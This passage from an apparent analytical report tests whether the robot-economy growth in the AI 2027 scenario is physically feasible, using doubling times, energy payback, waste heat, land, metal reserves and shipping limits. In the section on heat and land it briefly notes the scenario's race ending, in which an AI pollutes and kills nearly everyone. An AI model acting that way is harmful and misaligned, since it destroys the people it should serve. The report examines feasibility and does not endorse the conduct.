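| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Farming | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which gives no raw data. The figures for farming, chips and the whole economy come from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. That paper measures how much research effort progress takes, so its figures fit the table only if research grows at the same rate as production. Forethought treats chips as an outlier and guesses that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

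To see what this guess implies, let K be the stock of robots and other capital relative to its starting size, and n the number of doublings that it takes to double the growth rate. The stock then grows according to

dK/dt = g × K^(1 + 1/n)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before it, or 79% as long if n is 3. Because the times keep shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period of n/g, which is about 1.44 × n × the doubling time at the start. With n = 3 and a starting doubling time of one year, that period is 4.3 years. It is 1.4 years for n = 1 and 7.2 years for n = 5 (this report's calculations).

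Nothing can grow to infinite size, so 4.3 years is the longest the assumptions could all hold, not a forecast. In practice, one would fail sooner. A month before the end of the period, the formula already gives a doubling time of one week and a stock 140,000 times its starting size. The figure also depends on small modelling choices. If the growth rate jumped after every three full doublings instead of rising continuously, the period would be six years.

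First, the formula leaves out delays. Experience curves measure cost, and a cheaper factory isn't necessarily faster to build. Binder gives a simple model in which new capital starts work only after a delay of L years. If capital would grow at rate a without the delay, its actual growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gL). If production became 52 times as efficient, the doubling time would fall from a year to a week without a delay. With a three-month delay, it would fall from 14 months to 38 days, and a further tenfold gain in efficiency would only reduce it to 19 days (calculated for this report).

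The curves also don't show whether costs fall because factories build more or because researchers have had more time. Production usually grows over time, so a cost that halved while production doubled three times may also have had fifteen years of research behind it. Forethought thinks robot technology now doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If improvement depended only on time and efficiency doubled every two years, the doubling time after 4.3 years would be 2.7 months instead of zero (this report's calculation). AI researchers could probably speed this up a good deal, but the experience curve doesn't show how much.

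Forethought checks whether robots would fill the planet before the doubling time got very short. It assumes that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powers humanoids that use 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. That would support 100 trillion robots. People had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Forethought made this estimate in 2025, so production could grow by nine orders of magnitude. With n = 3, this shortens the doubling time from a year to a few hours, and with n = 5 to a few days. With n = 1, it drops below a second, which is a good reason not to trust the curve over so wide a range.

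Starting from humanoids makes the room for learning look much larger than it is for the rest of industry, because power stations and steelworks already operate on a world scale. The same 5% of sunlight is about 560 times the 18 terawatts that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for current world power use. If most of industry gets cheaper only as it outgrows its present size, 560-fold growth would shorten a one-year doubling time to about six weeks with n = 3, and to three and a half months with n = 5 (this report's calculations). Forethought acknowledges that any essential type of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

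### Faster growth with methods that already exist

An experience curve doesn't show which changes make production cheaper. Binder looks for some of them in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, considering only methods that factories have used at some point since 1947. Those methods suited an economy with expensive labour and cheap capital, whereas in a robot economy labour would be cheap and capital expensive.

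The most certain saving is on things a company needs only because it employs people. A mining company buys lunches and payroll software, rents offices and puts cabs on its trucks, none of which a fully automated one would need. Most of the saving comes from office and commercial buildings.

AI could also run every plant as well as the best ones. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder counts only about a third of the raw spread between plants, because the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement errors. Half of the remaining gain is saved labour, which hardly matters once labour is cheap, so this change would shorten the doubling time only a little.

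Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could have a larger effect. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in thirty years, so a machine that lasts thirty years is a negligible part of the total for most of its life. Builders would do better to make a lighter machine that wears out sooner. Binder is unsure how far this could go. His upper limits for each type of equipment are engineering estimates produced by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

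Finally, factories could use more labour and less machinery if robot labour is as cheap as Binder estimates, with robots and computing costing roughly 8% of the human wage they replace. He estimates the effect in two ways. One uses a standard economic formula for swapping labour and capital, which he warns against taking too seriously because it extrapolates from small changes in wages. The other uses input-output tables for 97 industries from five years between 1947 and 2017, from which he uses the model to select the best method for each industry. Older methods could help because the fastest rate at which the US economy could copy itself has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with machinery. A steel mill from 1947 might need fifty workers where a modern one needs five, but it uses less capital per ton.

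The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. All of them assume that plants run day and night and that the economy reinvests everything.

| What changes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No equipment or services for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, plus old methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| All four changes, with 2017 methods as the starting point | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
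| Old methods for all 97 industries, plus the first three changes | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The 7.6 months implied by the appendix to *AI 2027* falls within that range, so it may not require new technology, but it does require very fast construction. Binder assumes that permits take no time and that every project matches the fastest building times anyone has demonstrated, except for steps with a physical minimum time, such as curing concrete. An economy that gave part of its output to consumers would grow more slowly. In his essay, Binder estimates that reinvesting only half would lengthen a doubling time of roughly a year to 20 months. The same ratio would turn four to eight months into about seven to thirteen (this report's calculation).

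Binder doubts that existing methods could go much faster than this, but expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones. Estimates of doubling times in weeks or days therefore have to assume machines that nobody has built, and the usual evidence that such machines are possible comes from biology.

### Flies, rats and algae

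Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought considers them too simple to rebuild an economy. It looks instead at animals with brains, which can at least respond to their surroundings in complicated ways. A population of fruit flies can double in days under good conditions. Rats, its more conservative example, take about six weeks. Forethought concludes from these cases that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast robots could eventually double.

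These examples show that physics allows complicated, self-repairing things to multiply that fast. But their doubling times cover much less of the production process than a robot economy's would. A laboratory rat eats grain that people grew, milled and delivered, so its six-week doubling time doesn't include doubling the farms and lorries that supply it. In the terms used for factories, a rat colony has low closure. Living things also build themselves mostly from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which they get from air, water and food at ordinary temperatures. None of them smelts steel or makes computer chips, and a robot economy would have to do both before it could launch a rocket.

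The algae in *AI 2027* avoid part of this objection because they live on sunlight and seawater. Two months is also long enough for them to cover the ocean at two doublings a day. A cell ten micrometres across covers 10^−10 square metres and the ocean covers 3.6 × 10^14, so one cell would have to double just over 80 times to form a single layer, which takes about 40 days.

The cells would also have to spread. To drift 20,000 kilometres in 40 days, they would need a current of almost six metres a second, more than twice the top speed of the Gulf Stream, so someone would have to release them in many places at once. The layer would have to stay thin, too. If algae turned 5% of strong sunlight into growth, a square metre would produce about 40 grams of dry matter a day. A layer that doubles twice a day adds three times its starting weight each day, so the algae could grow that fast only while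 the layer weighed less than about 14 grams per square metre, far less than an industrial economy would (this report's calculations).

Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipate the objection that algae can't make machines. They point out that a plant or insect's body has to contain everything it needs to reproduce, while an economy can divide the work among specialised factories, with vehicles carrying parts between them. In their example, other engineered species eat the algae and turn them into more useful products, which floating factories use to build rockets and more factories.

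Specialisation would help, since a factory that makes only one part can make it much faster than an organism that has to make all its own parts. But in the long run, the whole system can only grow as fast as its slowest essential part. If the algae doubled twice a day and the floating factories doubled once a year, the number of rockets would double about once a year, and most of the algae would go to waste. The example therefore needs a separate argument about how fast the factories could double, which *AI 2027* doesn't provide.

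Energy is another possible limit. In the forum discussion of Forethought's note, one objection was that today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, which would rule out doubling in days or weeks. One commenter replied that this limit comes from current panels, not physics, since duckweed, a small floating plant, collects enough sunlight to double in a day or two. *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports a weaker version of the reply. It estimates that power systems designed to be light and short-lived could double in between ten days and a month, even counting the factories that make them. But it also notes that algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances, and that robots, vehicles and chips might grow more slowly than the power supply.

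### Nanotechnology as the last stage

Forethought expects the shortest doubling times in a final nanotechnology stage, when very small machines could build a wide range of structures. Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this technology atomically precise manufacturing and discusses the case for weekly doublings.

Small machines have an advantage in speed. If a robot arm is a tenth as long and its tip moves just as fast, each movement takes a tenth of the time. The small arm weighs about a thousandth as much and handles parts a thousandth as heavy, so it can process its own weight ten times as fast. Small objects also have more surface for their volume, which lets them take in materials faster. These gains don't apply equally to every process. A tiny machine shop also makes only tiny products, so the small machines would eventually have to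 build larger ones.

Bacteria are the best evidence that such machines are possible, but they make a narrow range of products. Nobody has built a small machine that can copy itself and also make whatever its designer wants. Very small machines would also still need cables to move power across a country and batteries to store it overnight, and Binder finds that those two needs would keep the doubling time in weeks. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days for a system that does all its work in the place where it collects sunlight.

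An ending that relies on nanotechnology needs a date for the invention of nanotechnology as well as a growth rate. We can't get that date from experience with ordinary factories, because nanotechnology would replace factory methods rather than improve them. A superintelligence might find a design quickly, but it would still have to build the first machines with existing tools and test them.

### Checking the dates in the race ending

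At the growth rate in the appendix to *AI 2027*, the robot economy in the race ending would roughly quadruple between the end of 2028 and early 2030, far too little to fill large parts of the ocean. The story doesn't give the size of the original zones, so a reader has to assume one to work out how fast the economy would have to grow.

A starting area of 1,000 square kilometres is generous for a million robots a month. At the output per square foot that Epoch AI estimates for humanoid factories, the assembly plants would cover about 12 square kilometres, leaving eighty times as much space for suppliers and power. Growing from 1,000 square kilometres to 131 million, a quarter of the Earth's surface, takes 17 doublings. Fitting these into the 15 months from the end of 2028 to the end of March 2030 would require a doubling every 27 days on average. At one doubling a year, the zones would reach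 about 2,400 square kilometres in that time.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumed starting area, as the table shows (all figures are this report's calculations).

| Area of the zones at the end of 2028 | Doublings to 131 million square km | Average doubling time | Speed compared with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 square km | 20.3 | 22 days | 16 times |
| 1,000 square km | 17.0 | 27 days | 14 times |
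| 10,000 square km, about the size of Lebanon | 13.7 | 33 days | 11 times |
| 100,000 square km, about the size of Iceland | 10.4 | 44 days | 8 times |
| 1 million square km, about the size of Egypt | 7.0 | 65 days | 6 times |

A steady doubling time of 7.6 months would require the zones to cover 33 million square kilometres at the start, which is more than the area of Africa. The size of the target also makes little difference. If "large parts of the ocean" means only a tenth of it, growth from 1,000 square kilometres still takes 15 doublings, or one a month.

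The problem is worse because the original zones in the story become overcrowded only in late 2029, so most of the spread has to happen after that. If they covered 1,000 square kilometres and filled up at the end of November, the economy would have to double 17 times in four months, or about once a week.

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect growth to accelerate, so a checker should work out how much acceleration the dates require if the growth rate rises along an experience curve from the end of 2028. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the growth rate would have to double every 0.87 doublings of the economy, which is faster than Forethought's range of one to five. Starting from 7.6 months, it would have to double every 1.4 doublings, which is within the range. But by March 2030 the same curve would have factories doubling every hour, which is impossible (this report's calculations).

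A sudden change of technology fits better. If the zones doubled every 7.6 months until mid-2029 and every 17 days after that, they would fill a quarter of the planet on time. Seventeen days is within the range that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for a redesigned power system alone, but in the story the entire economy, including chips and robots, would have to reach that speed about a year after the zones opened. Going from a doubling every twenty years to one every 17 days would also be an acceleration of 2.6 orders of magnitude, far more than the 1.5 in the appendix.

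The best defence of the dates is that area is a poor measure of economic size. Suppose the original zones contain a tonne of buildings and machinery per square metre, while most of the new area is floating plastic solar film that weighs 100 grams per square metre. Covering 131 million square kilometres would then take about 13 times the weight of the original zones, or 3.7 doublings. That is one doubling every four months, the fast end of Binder's range. If floats and cables brought the weight to a kilogram per square metre, the economy would need seven doublings, or one every two months (this report's calculations). *AI 2027* mentions solar panels along with factories when the robots spread over the prairies and icecaps, but it doesn't describe what fills the ocean.

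A writer who wants the ocean full of factories can instead change the date. If factories covered 1,000 square kilometres at the end of 2028 and doubled in area every year, they would cover a quarter of the Earth's surface at the end of 2045. They would reach that area in autumn 2039 with a doubling time of 7.6 months, and in late summer 2034 with one of four months. With Forethought's kind of acceleration, an initial doubling time of one year and n = 3, they would reach it in spring 2033, if the planet could supply the energy and materials.

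## Adding up the energy and raw materials

Every new factory in a robot economy needs electricity, steel and copper, but neither ending of *AI 2027* gives the amounts. Kokotajlo and colleagues do estimate that AI itself uses 38 gigawatts (GW) of power worldwide in 2026, and that the United States accounts for 33 GW of this, or 2.5% of the country's generating capacity.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the robot economy first relies on human mines and power stations. By the time it is as large as the human economy, its factories have built "huge quantities" of mining robots and solar panels ahead of demand, and perhaps fusion plants. In a footnote, they say they don't think raw materials would run out, because millions of superintelligences would have found new mines and better ways to process ore. Their examples are new chemical methods for processing ore and robots that strip the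 seabed for rare minerals.

To check this, a reader has to work out how much energy and metal the robot economy would use at each date.

### Turning a doubling time into watts and tonnes

The simplest method is to assume that the robot economy starts with a given share of the world economy and that each unit of capital always takes the same energy and metals. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), and its buildings, cables and machines contain roughly 450 million tonnes of copper. A robot economy with 1% of both would start with 0.2 TW and 4.5 million tonnes of copper. The table shows both amounts doubling every year (all figures are this report's calculations).

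| Years after the start | Energy use | Area of solar panels | Copper added that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 TW | 10,000 square km | 4.5 million tonnes |
| 4 | 3.2 TW | 80,000 square km | 36 million tonnes |
| 7 | 26 TW | 640,000 square km | 290 million tonnes |
| 10 | 205 TW | 5 million square km | 2.3 billion tonnes |
| 13 | 1,640 TW | 41 million square km | 18 billion tonnes |

The area column assumes panels deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, which Binder expects from an advanced design in a sunny place. Today's solar farms leave gaps between rows and deliver perhaps 10, so they would need four times the land.

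Most of this energy goes into making steel, concrete, chips and more power equipment, and running the robots takes little of it. Binder allows about 1 kilowatt for a working robot and 12 kilowatts for a server that does the mental work of about 130 workers. At a million robots a month, the 12 million built in the first year would use 12 GW. If each did the work of four people, their servers would use another 4 or 5 GW (this report's calculation). The total of 16 or 17 GW is less than half of what *AI 2027* gives for AI in 2026.

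Power figures are easy to misread because some refer to capacity and others to average output. *AI 2027* gives the capacity of American power plants as 1.34 TW, but they generate only about 0.5 TW on average. Data centres that constantly drew 33 GW, or 2.5% of that capacity, would therefore use 6 or 7% of the country's electricity. The difference is larger for solar panels, which produce nothing at night. The world installed roughly 650 GW of panels in 2025, and these will deliver about 100 GW on average. To add an average of 0.2 TW in its first year from solar power alone, the robot economy in the table would need about 1.3 TW of panels, twice the 2025 total (this report's calculations). Existing panel factories could probably make nearly that many, but they could not make the 2.7 TW needed in the second year or the 5.3 TW in the third.

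### The energy that power plants cost to build

A solar panel adds to the energy supply only after it has generated as much energy as it took to make. If it takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. If all the panels' output went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most a tenth a day, doubling in about seven days (10 × ln 2). The rest of the economy can't outgrow its power supply for long, so the payback time limits its growth too.

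If the payback time is P years and a share f of the electricity goes into making new power equipment, the electricity supply grows at a rate of f/P a year. Binder puts P at about one year for today's large solar farms. Doubling every year requires a growth rate of 0.69, so 69% of the electricity would have to go into making panels, leaving 31% for everything else. The 7.6-month doubling time implied by the appendix to *AI 2027* requires a rate of 1.1, which such panels could not reach even if all their electricity went into making more panels (this report's calculations). Coal and gas could make up the difference, but only while the robot economy was still small compared with the world's fuel supply.

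A scenario that counts new solar capacity but leaves out the energy needed to build it would overstate the power available for other uses, by a factor of three in the yearly case. Readers can catch this error by asking what powered the panel factories.

Binder used the input-output tables to calculate a payback time for each industry, measured in that industry's own product. He assumes that robots do all the work, plants run day and night, and nobody builds anything that only human workers need. The table converts his figures from years.

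| Industry | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback if everything runs on solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| *Fastest doubling of the whole economy* | *7.2 months* | *17 months* |

With current technology, energy limits growth more than any other sector, and switching from fossil fuels to today's solar panels would more than double the doubling time. The whole economy grows more slowly than any single payback time suggests, because each industry also needs other industries' products. The comparison between the two columns is more useful than the 7.2-month figure, since another part of Binder's series gives 9.5 months for a similar economy.

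Binder finds that even free energy would raise the growth rate in the first column only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.5. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but not for many doublings. Binder estimates that people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. There is far more coal, and companies already turn some of it into liquid fuel, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

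### A power system designed to last one year

Binder then asks how little energy it could take to build a solar power system. Each material has a thermodynamic minimum, the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, below which no process could make it from what the ground and air contain. The most efficient iron and aluminium plants use about twice this minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. For copper, the chemistry needs almost no energy, but miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

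Better chemistry therefore can't save much, so Binder looks for savings in using less material. Most of a normal panel's weight is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Since short-lived equipment suits a fast-growing economy, Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, rolls out over the ground and is held down by steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are made of perovskites, a family of crystals that work at a thickness of half a micrometre. Aluminium lines carry the power. Iron-air batteries store it by turning iron ore into metal, release it by letting the metal rust, and return about 55% of the energy put in.

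With storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, this system would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make its materials, or 3.4 days if every process used only the thermodynamic minimum. A 3,000-kilometre line would raise the 10.4 days to 28. If factories used the power on site and only in daylight, it would take 1.7 days.

The factories that make the system take energy to build as well. An aluminium smelting cell in Binder's design takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces metal that embodies 62 terajoules a year. It has to run for 16 days before as much energy has passed through it as went into it. Adding up all 36 processes for the system with the 1,000-kilometre line and storage gives

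10.4g + 154g² = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. The first term is for the energy in the materials. The second is for the energy in the factories, and it grows with the square of g because faster growth leaves less time to spread that energy over. The solution is g = 0.054, a doubling every 13 days. Someone who left out the factories would get seven days (this report's calculation). Binder's allowance for processing and construction time raises the 13 days to 16.

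This is a limit for some later technology, so it is weak evidence about 2029. Binder allows for "decades of engineering advances". Nobody yet makes the perovskite cells at scale, and tests of the battery's catalyst have lasted only hundreds of hours, but it would have to work for a year. The AI model Claude helped design the system and size the factories. Most of those factories are only modestly lighter than today's, but the delivery vehicles recover their energy 19 times as fast as today's road haulage, mainly because they would run far more of the time. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, though an energy payback time of around ten days seems fairly robust because the energy is spread over so many components.

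Few other estimates exist to compare with his. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for engineering studies that define a technology, state what the AI can do, and then estimate how long development would take or what it would need. It cites Binder's energy study as the only public example that came to mind. But Binder's study mostly covers what an economy with abundant robots could build, and a scenario also needs the date when AI would finish developing the film and the batteries. If human engineers would take twenty years to develop them, a scenario that has them in use in 2029 requires AI to go roughly twenty times faster, in work that includes leaving panels outdoors to see how they age.

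### Heat and land

Almost all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, today's energy use of 20 TW comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. Six doublings of energy use would raise that to 2.5 watts per square metre, which is close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. On the usual estimates of the climate's response, that would eventually warm the planet by about 2 °C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

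Growth could not continue much beyond that. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 122,000 TW in total. Today's energy use of 20 TW would reach that level after 12.6 doublings, which would take less than 13 years at one doubling a year. An economy that started with 1% of today's energy use would take a little over 19 years. The planet would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now, and would be almost 50 °C hotter (this report's calculations).

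Solar power changes this sum because much of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The added heat depends on how much darker the panel is than the surface it covers. The next table assumes that a panel reflects 10% of the light and delivers 20% as electricity. For comparison, it includes a fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity (this report's calculations, with typical values for each surface).

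| Source of power | Sunlight the bare surface reflects | Heat added per unit of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Panels on open ocean | 6% | Slightly below zero |
| Panels on prairie | 20% | 0.5 |
| Panels on desert sand | 35% | 1.25 |
| Fusion plant | Does not apply | 2.5 |
| Panels on an icecap | 80% | 3.5 |

Solar panels usually add less heat to the planet than fusion plants of the same output, but panels on the icecaps, as in the race ending, would add more. Near the poles, they would also spend months in the dark.

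An economy that runs on solar panels on Earth would run out of land before it ran out of sunlight. If panels supply 40 watts per square metre, producing 20 TW would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. After six doublings, the panels would cover slightly more than the area of Africa. Covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 8.2 doublings from today, and covering the oceans as well would allow ten (this report's calculations, which ignore how little sun some places get). Such an economy therefore couldn't reach the limit of 12.6 doublings.

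Heat also matters within a single zone. A zone the size of Lebanon that used 1 TW would give off about 100 watts per square metre, half the average sunlight in a sunny place. If that power came from outside the zone or from fusion, the zone would need a lot of cooling.

These limits matter more in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. The AI in the race ending is willing to pollute and then kills nearly everyone, so a few degrees of warming would do little to stop it. In the slowdown ending, people still live on Earth and fusion arrives in 2029. If they wanted to keep the extra heat below 1 watt per square metre, they could generate only about 200 TW of electricity from fusion (this report's calculation).

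### Reserves and the metal already in use

People often confuse three measures of how much metal the Earth contains. Reserves are the part of known deposits that companies could mine profitably today. Resources also include deposits that might become worth mining later and, in some estimates, deposits that geologists expect to exist but haven't found. Crustal abundance is a metal's average concentration in ordinary rock, which is very low but adds up to an enormous total. For copper, the US Geological Survey's 2026 figures give reserves of 980 million tonnes and identified resources of 1.5 billion tonnes. The top kilometre of the continents contains more than 10 trillion tonnes of copper (this report's estimate).

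Reserves are more like a company's stock of goods than a fixed total. In 1970, the world had about 280 million tonnes of copper reserves. Mines have since produced around 700 million tonnes, yet reserves have more than tripled. Dividing the 1970 figure by yearly consumption would have suggested that copper would run out in a few decades. But new reserves come from exploration and test drilling, so they won't necessarily appear as fast as a robot economy would use them up.

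Subject to that caution, the table shows how many doublings of the world economy would use up today's reserves if each unit of output kept using the same amount of each input. The iron and copper reserves come from the Geological Survey. The other inputs are rounded estimates. The figures for neodymium, the rare earth in the strong magnets of robot motors, are set at a sixth of all rare-earth reserves and output.

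| Metal | Reserves | Mined per year | In use now | Doublings if mine output doubles yearly | Doublings of the metal in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, mostly for steel | 87 billion tonnes | 1.6 billion | 35 billion | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Copper | 980 million tonnes | 23 million | 450 million | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Neodymium | 15 million tonnes | 67,000 | 0.5 million | 7.3 | 5 |

The last two columns show how many doublings the reserves allow, calculated in two ways. The first column uses the usual method, in which mine output starts at today's level and doubles each year. If R is the reserves and M is the yearly output, the reserves last for log₂(1 + R ln 2 / M) doublings. But a robot economy has to double its capital, and if each unit of capital keeps needing the same materials, that means doubling all the copper in its cables and motors. The second column therefore uses S, the metal already in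 use, and the reserves last for log₂(1 + R/S) doublings, which is fewer than two for iron and copper (all figures are this report's calculations).

More doublings are possible if only the robot economy grows. A robot economy that started with 1% of the copper in use and doubled every year would use up today's reserves in its eighth year. It could grow for longer by recycling scrap from the human economy, which contains nearly half as much copper as the reserves.

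### Mines and smelters run short first

The robot economy would outgrow the world's copper mines almost four years before it used up the ore in known deposits. In the first table of this section, it adds 18 million tonnes of copper in its third year and 36 million in its fourth. Mines produce 23 million tonnes a year, so it would need more than they produce in the fourth year even if nobody else bought any copper. In a fast-growing economy, the amount that mines, smelters and refineries can deliver each year usually runs short before the amount in the ground does.

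Doubling the whole world's capital in a year would take 450 million tonnes of new copper, about 20 times what mines produce in a year. Running existing mines harder would not come close to supplying this. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that running plants nonstop would only slightly more than double the economy's growth rate. The rest would have to come from new mines and smelters, which builders would have to start years before the metal was needed, even without counting the time to get permits, so it matters that the factories in *AI 2027* build mining equipment ahead of demand. The scarce reducers in Epoch AI's parts list limit production in the same way.

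Binder's solar film uses very small amounts of some rare elements. Supplying 18 TW with it would take 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, a quarter of known reserves. But the world produces somewhat over 30,000 tonnes of iodine a year, so producing enough would take about 50 years at that rate (this report's calculation).

### Binder's case that scarcity is no hard barrier

Binder told Forethought in an interview that a shortage of raw materials would not be a hard barrier. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that companies would respond to scarcity by mining poorer ore, using more energy and equipment, or switching to other materials, and that none of this would cost enough to slow growth much, because mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron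 mines about one and a half times as much. That would lower the growth rate from 0.79 a year by about 0.02, lengthening a doubling time of ten and a half months by just over a week (this report's conversion). He considers even this slowdown an overestimate, because it assumes that factories keep using the same materials.

Poorer ore takes more energy to process, and the increase can be large. Ordinary rock contains perhaps 40 grams of copper per tonne, so producing a tonne of copper would take 25,000 tonnes of rock, more than a hundred times as much as now. If crushing and grinding took 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock, they would use about 1,800 megajoules per kilogram of copper, compared with 37 for copper from today's mines. Producing all of today's copper this way would take about 1.3 TW, or 6 to 7% of world energy use (this report's calculations). An economy with a lot of cheap power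 could supply that, although getting the copper out of the ground-up rock would take more energy.

The same method fails for much rarer metals. One reader of Binder's series estimated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Electronics use gold, so a very large robot economy would have to use less of it in each device or find a replacement.

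Substitution works best when the alternative is common and proven. Aluminium is far more abundant than copper and already carries most long-distance power. Binder estimates that motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which most factories could accept. Motors can also be built without rare-earth magnets, but they tend to be heavier for the same force, which matters more in a robot's arm than in a pump.

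Binder's solar film would use up known reserves of caesium at about 60 TW and of iodine at about 70 TW, both less than two doublings above current world energy use. He suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium. At the rate of copper use in his table, the panels would use up today's copper reserves at about 1,100 TW, with less than a fifth of the land covered, and all identified resources at 1,700 TW. He writes that copper would begin to run short only once panels covered most of the land, but this holds only if one also counts some 3.5 billion tonnes that the Geological Survey expects to exist in undiscovered deposits. Replacing much of the copper with aluminium would avoid the problem.

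### Critics who think it would take too long

Some of the sharpest recent criticism concerns time rather than the total amount of metal. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and hard science fiction writer, examines the race ending. He has always assumed that a collective of machines could surpass the best humans, but he objects that scenarios like *AI 2027* spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only a few vague paragraphs on how the AI would wipe out humanity. In his view, they treat the physical world like a chessboard, where the better player always finds a way to win. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner is.

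We can test his argument using the amounts in the race ending. As in the previous section, suppose that "large parts of the ocean" and the zones together cover a quarter of the Earth's surface by the end of March 2030, 15 months after production reaches a million robots a month. Ships carry about 12 billion tonnes of cargo a year. The table shows how long today's fleet would take to deliver the material if every tonne made one trip by sea (this report's calculations).

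| What covers a quarter of the Earth | Weight per square metre | Total weight | Time with today's ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic solar film | 100 grams | 13 billion tonnes | 1 year |
| Film with floats and cables | 1 kilogram | 131 billion tonnes | 11 years |
| Ordinary factories | 1 tonne | 131 trillion tonnes | 11,000 years |

Kaveh is clearly right if the ocean fills up with ordinary factories. Even if the materials were local, robots would have to dig up and process thousands of times as much as all the world's ships carry in a year. If the ocean is mostly covered with thin film, hauling is no longer the main problem, and the number of ships could grow along with everything else.

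Making the film would still take far too long. Binder's design contains about 68 grams of plastic per square metre, so covering a quarter of the Earth would take 9 billion tonnes, or about 20 years of world plastic production. With the wiring and power converters needed for local use, it would also take 3.1 billion tonnes of copper, which is three times the known reserves and 135 years of mine output. Aluminium could replace the copper at about half the weight and avoid the ore shortage, but 1.5 billion tonnes is still 21 years of world aluminium production (this report's calculations).

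Energy is a smaller obstacle. Making the film, wiring and converters would take about 790 exajoules, or 15 months of current world energy use, and the first panels would soon help power the factories that made the rest. Building enough of today's silicon panels to supply the same power would take about 260 years of world energy use (this report's calculations). So the race ending's dates are possible only with a light, short-lived power system like Binder's and with plastic and metal industries that grow more than tenfold within months.

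Binder and Kaveh disagree less about this than their conclusions suggest. Binder also expects the first doubling of an existing economy to take several years with today's production methods. Kaveh says that scenario writers assume a superintelligence could duplicate global supply chains overnight, which isn't quite fair to *AI 2027*, where the robots have nearly two years from the opening of the zones to early 2030. But two years is still short by Binder's figures, and slow hauling and processing is a much better argument against 2030 than against 2040 or 2050.

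geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, makes a similar objection from experience. The programmer George Hotz writes under that name, and his company comma makes a device about as complex as a phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, a component fails after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the oven that solders it. He thinks people can manage such problems, but that the speed of human thought is generally not what limits them. A boat from China takes three weeks however clever the customer is, and a chip takes three months to make. Looking at a picture of a data centre in the ocean from *AI 2040*, he asks whether its authors considered the barnacles.

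Such delays matter more the faster the economy is growing. Suppose materials make three voyages of three weeks each between the mine and the finished factory. Using the formula from the previous section, g = a × e^(−gL), these nine weeks would lengthen a doubling time of one year to 13.4 months, and a doubling time of one month to two months (this report's calculations). Binder expects builders of a very fast economy to put mines and factories close together for this reason. Binder also finds that the power supply could still double within about a month with delays of up to twelve days at every link in the chain. Failed parts are harder to put into such a formula because nobody knows in advance how many attempts a new machine will take.

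Arguments about oil, caesium, land and waste heat are about quantity, mostly after the world economy has doubled several times. Better figures or different materials can settle many of them. Kaveh and geohot raise questions about time, which matter most in the first few years. For a scenario set in 2029 or 2030, a reader learns more by asking how many smelters, plastics plants and ships exist at the start than how much copper is in the ground.

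## Testing for bottlenecks with economists' growth models

Smelters, ships and reducers could each be a temporary bottleneck for a robot economy, and a checker could find others. Economists ask more generally how much total output grows if some inputs become almost unlimited and others don't. In 2026, forecasts for a world with very capable AI ranged from growth of 3.5% a year to 30% or more. The forecasters disagree mainly about whether machines will take over all tasks or only nearly all of them, and how soon.

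### When machines can do all the work

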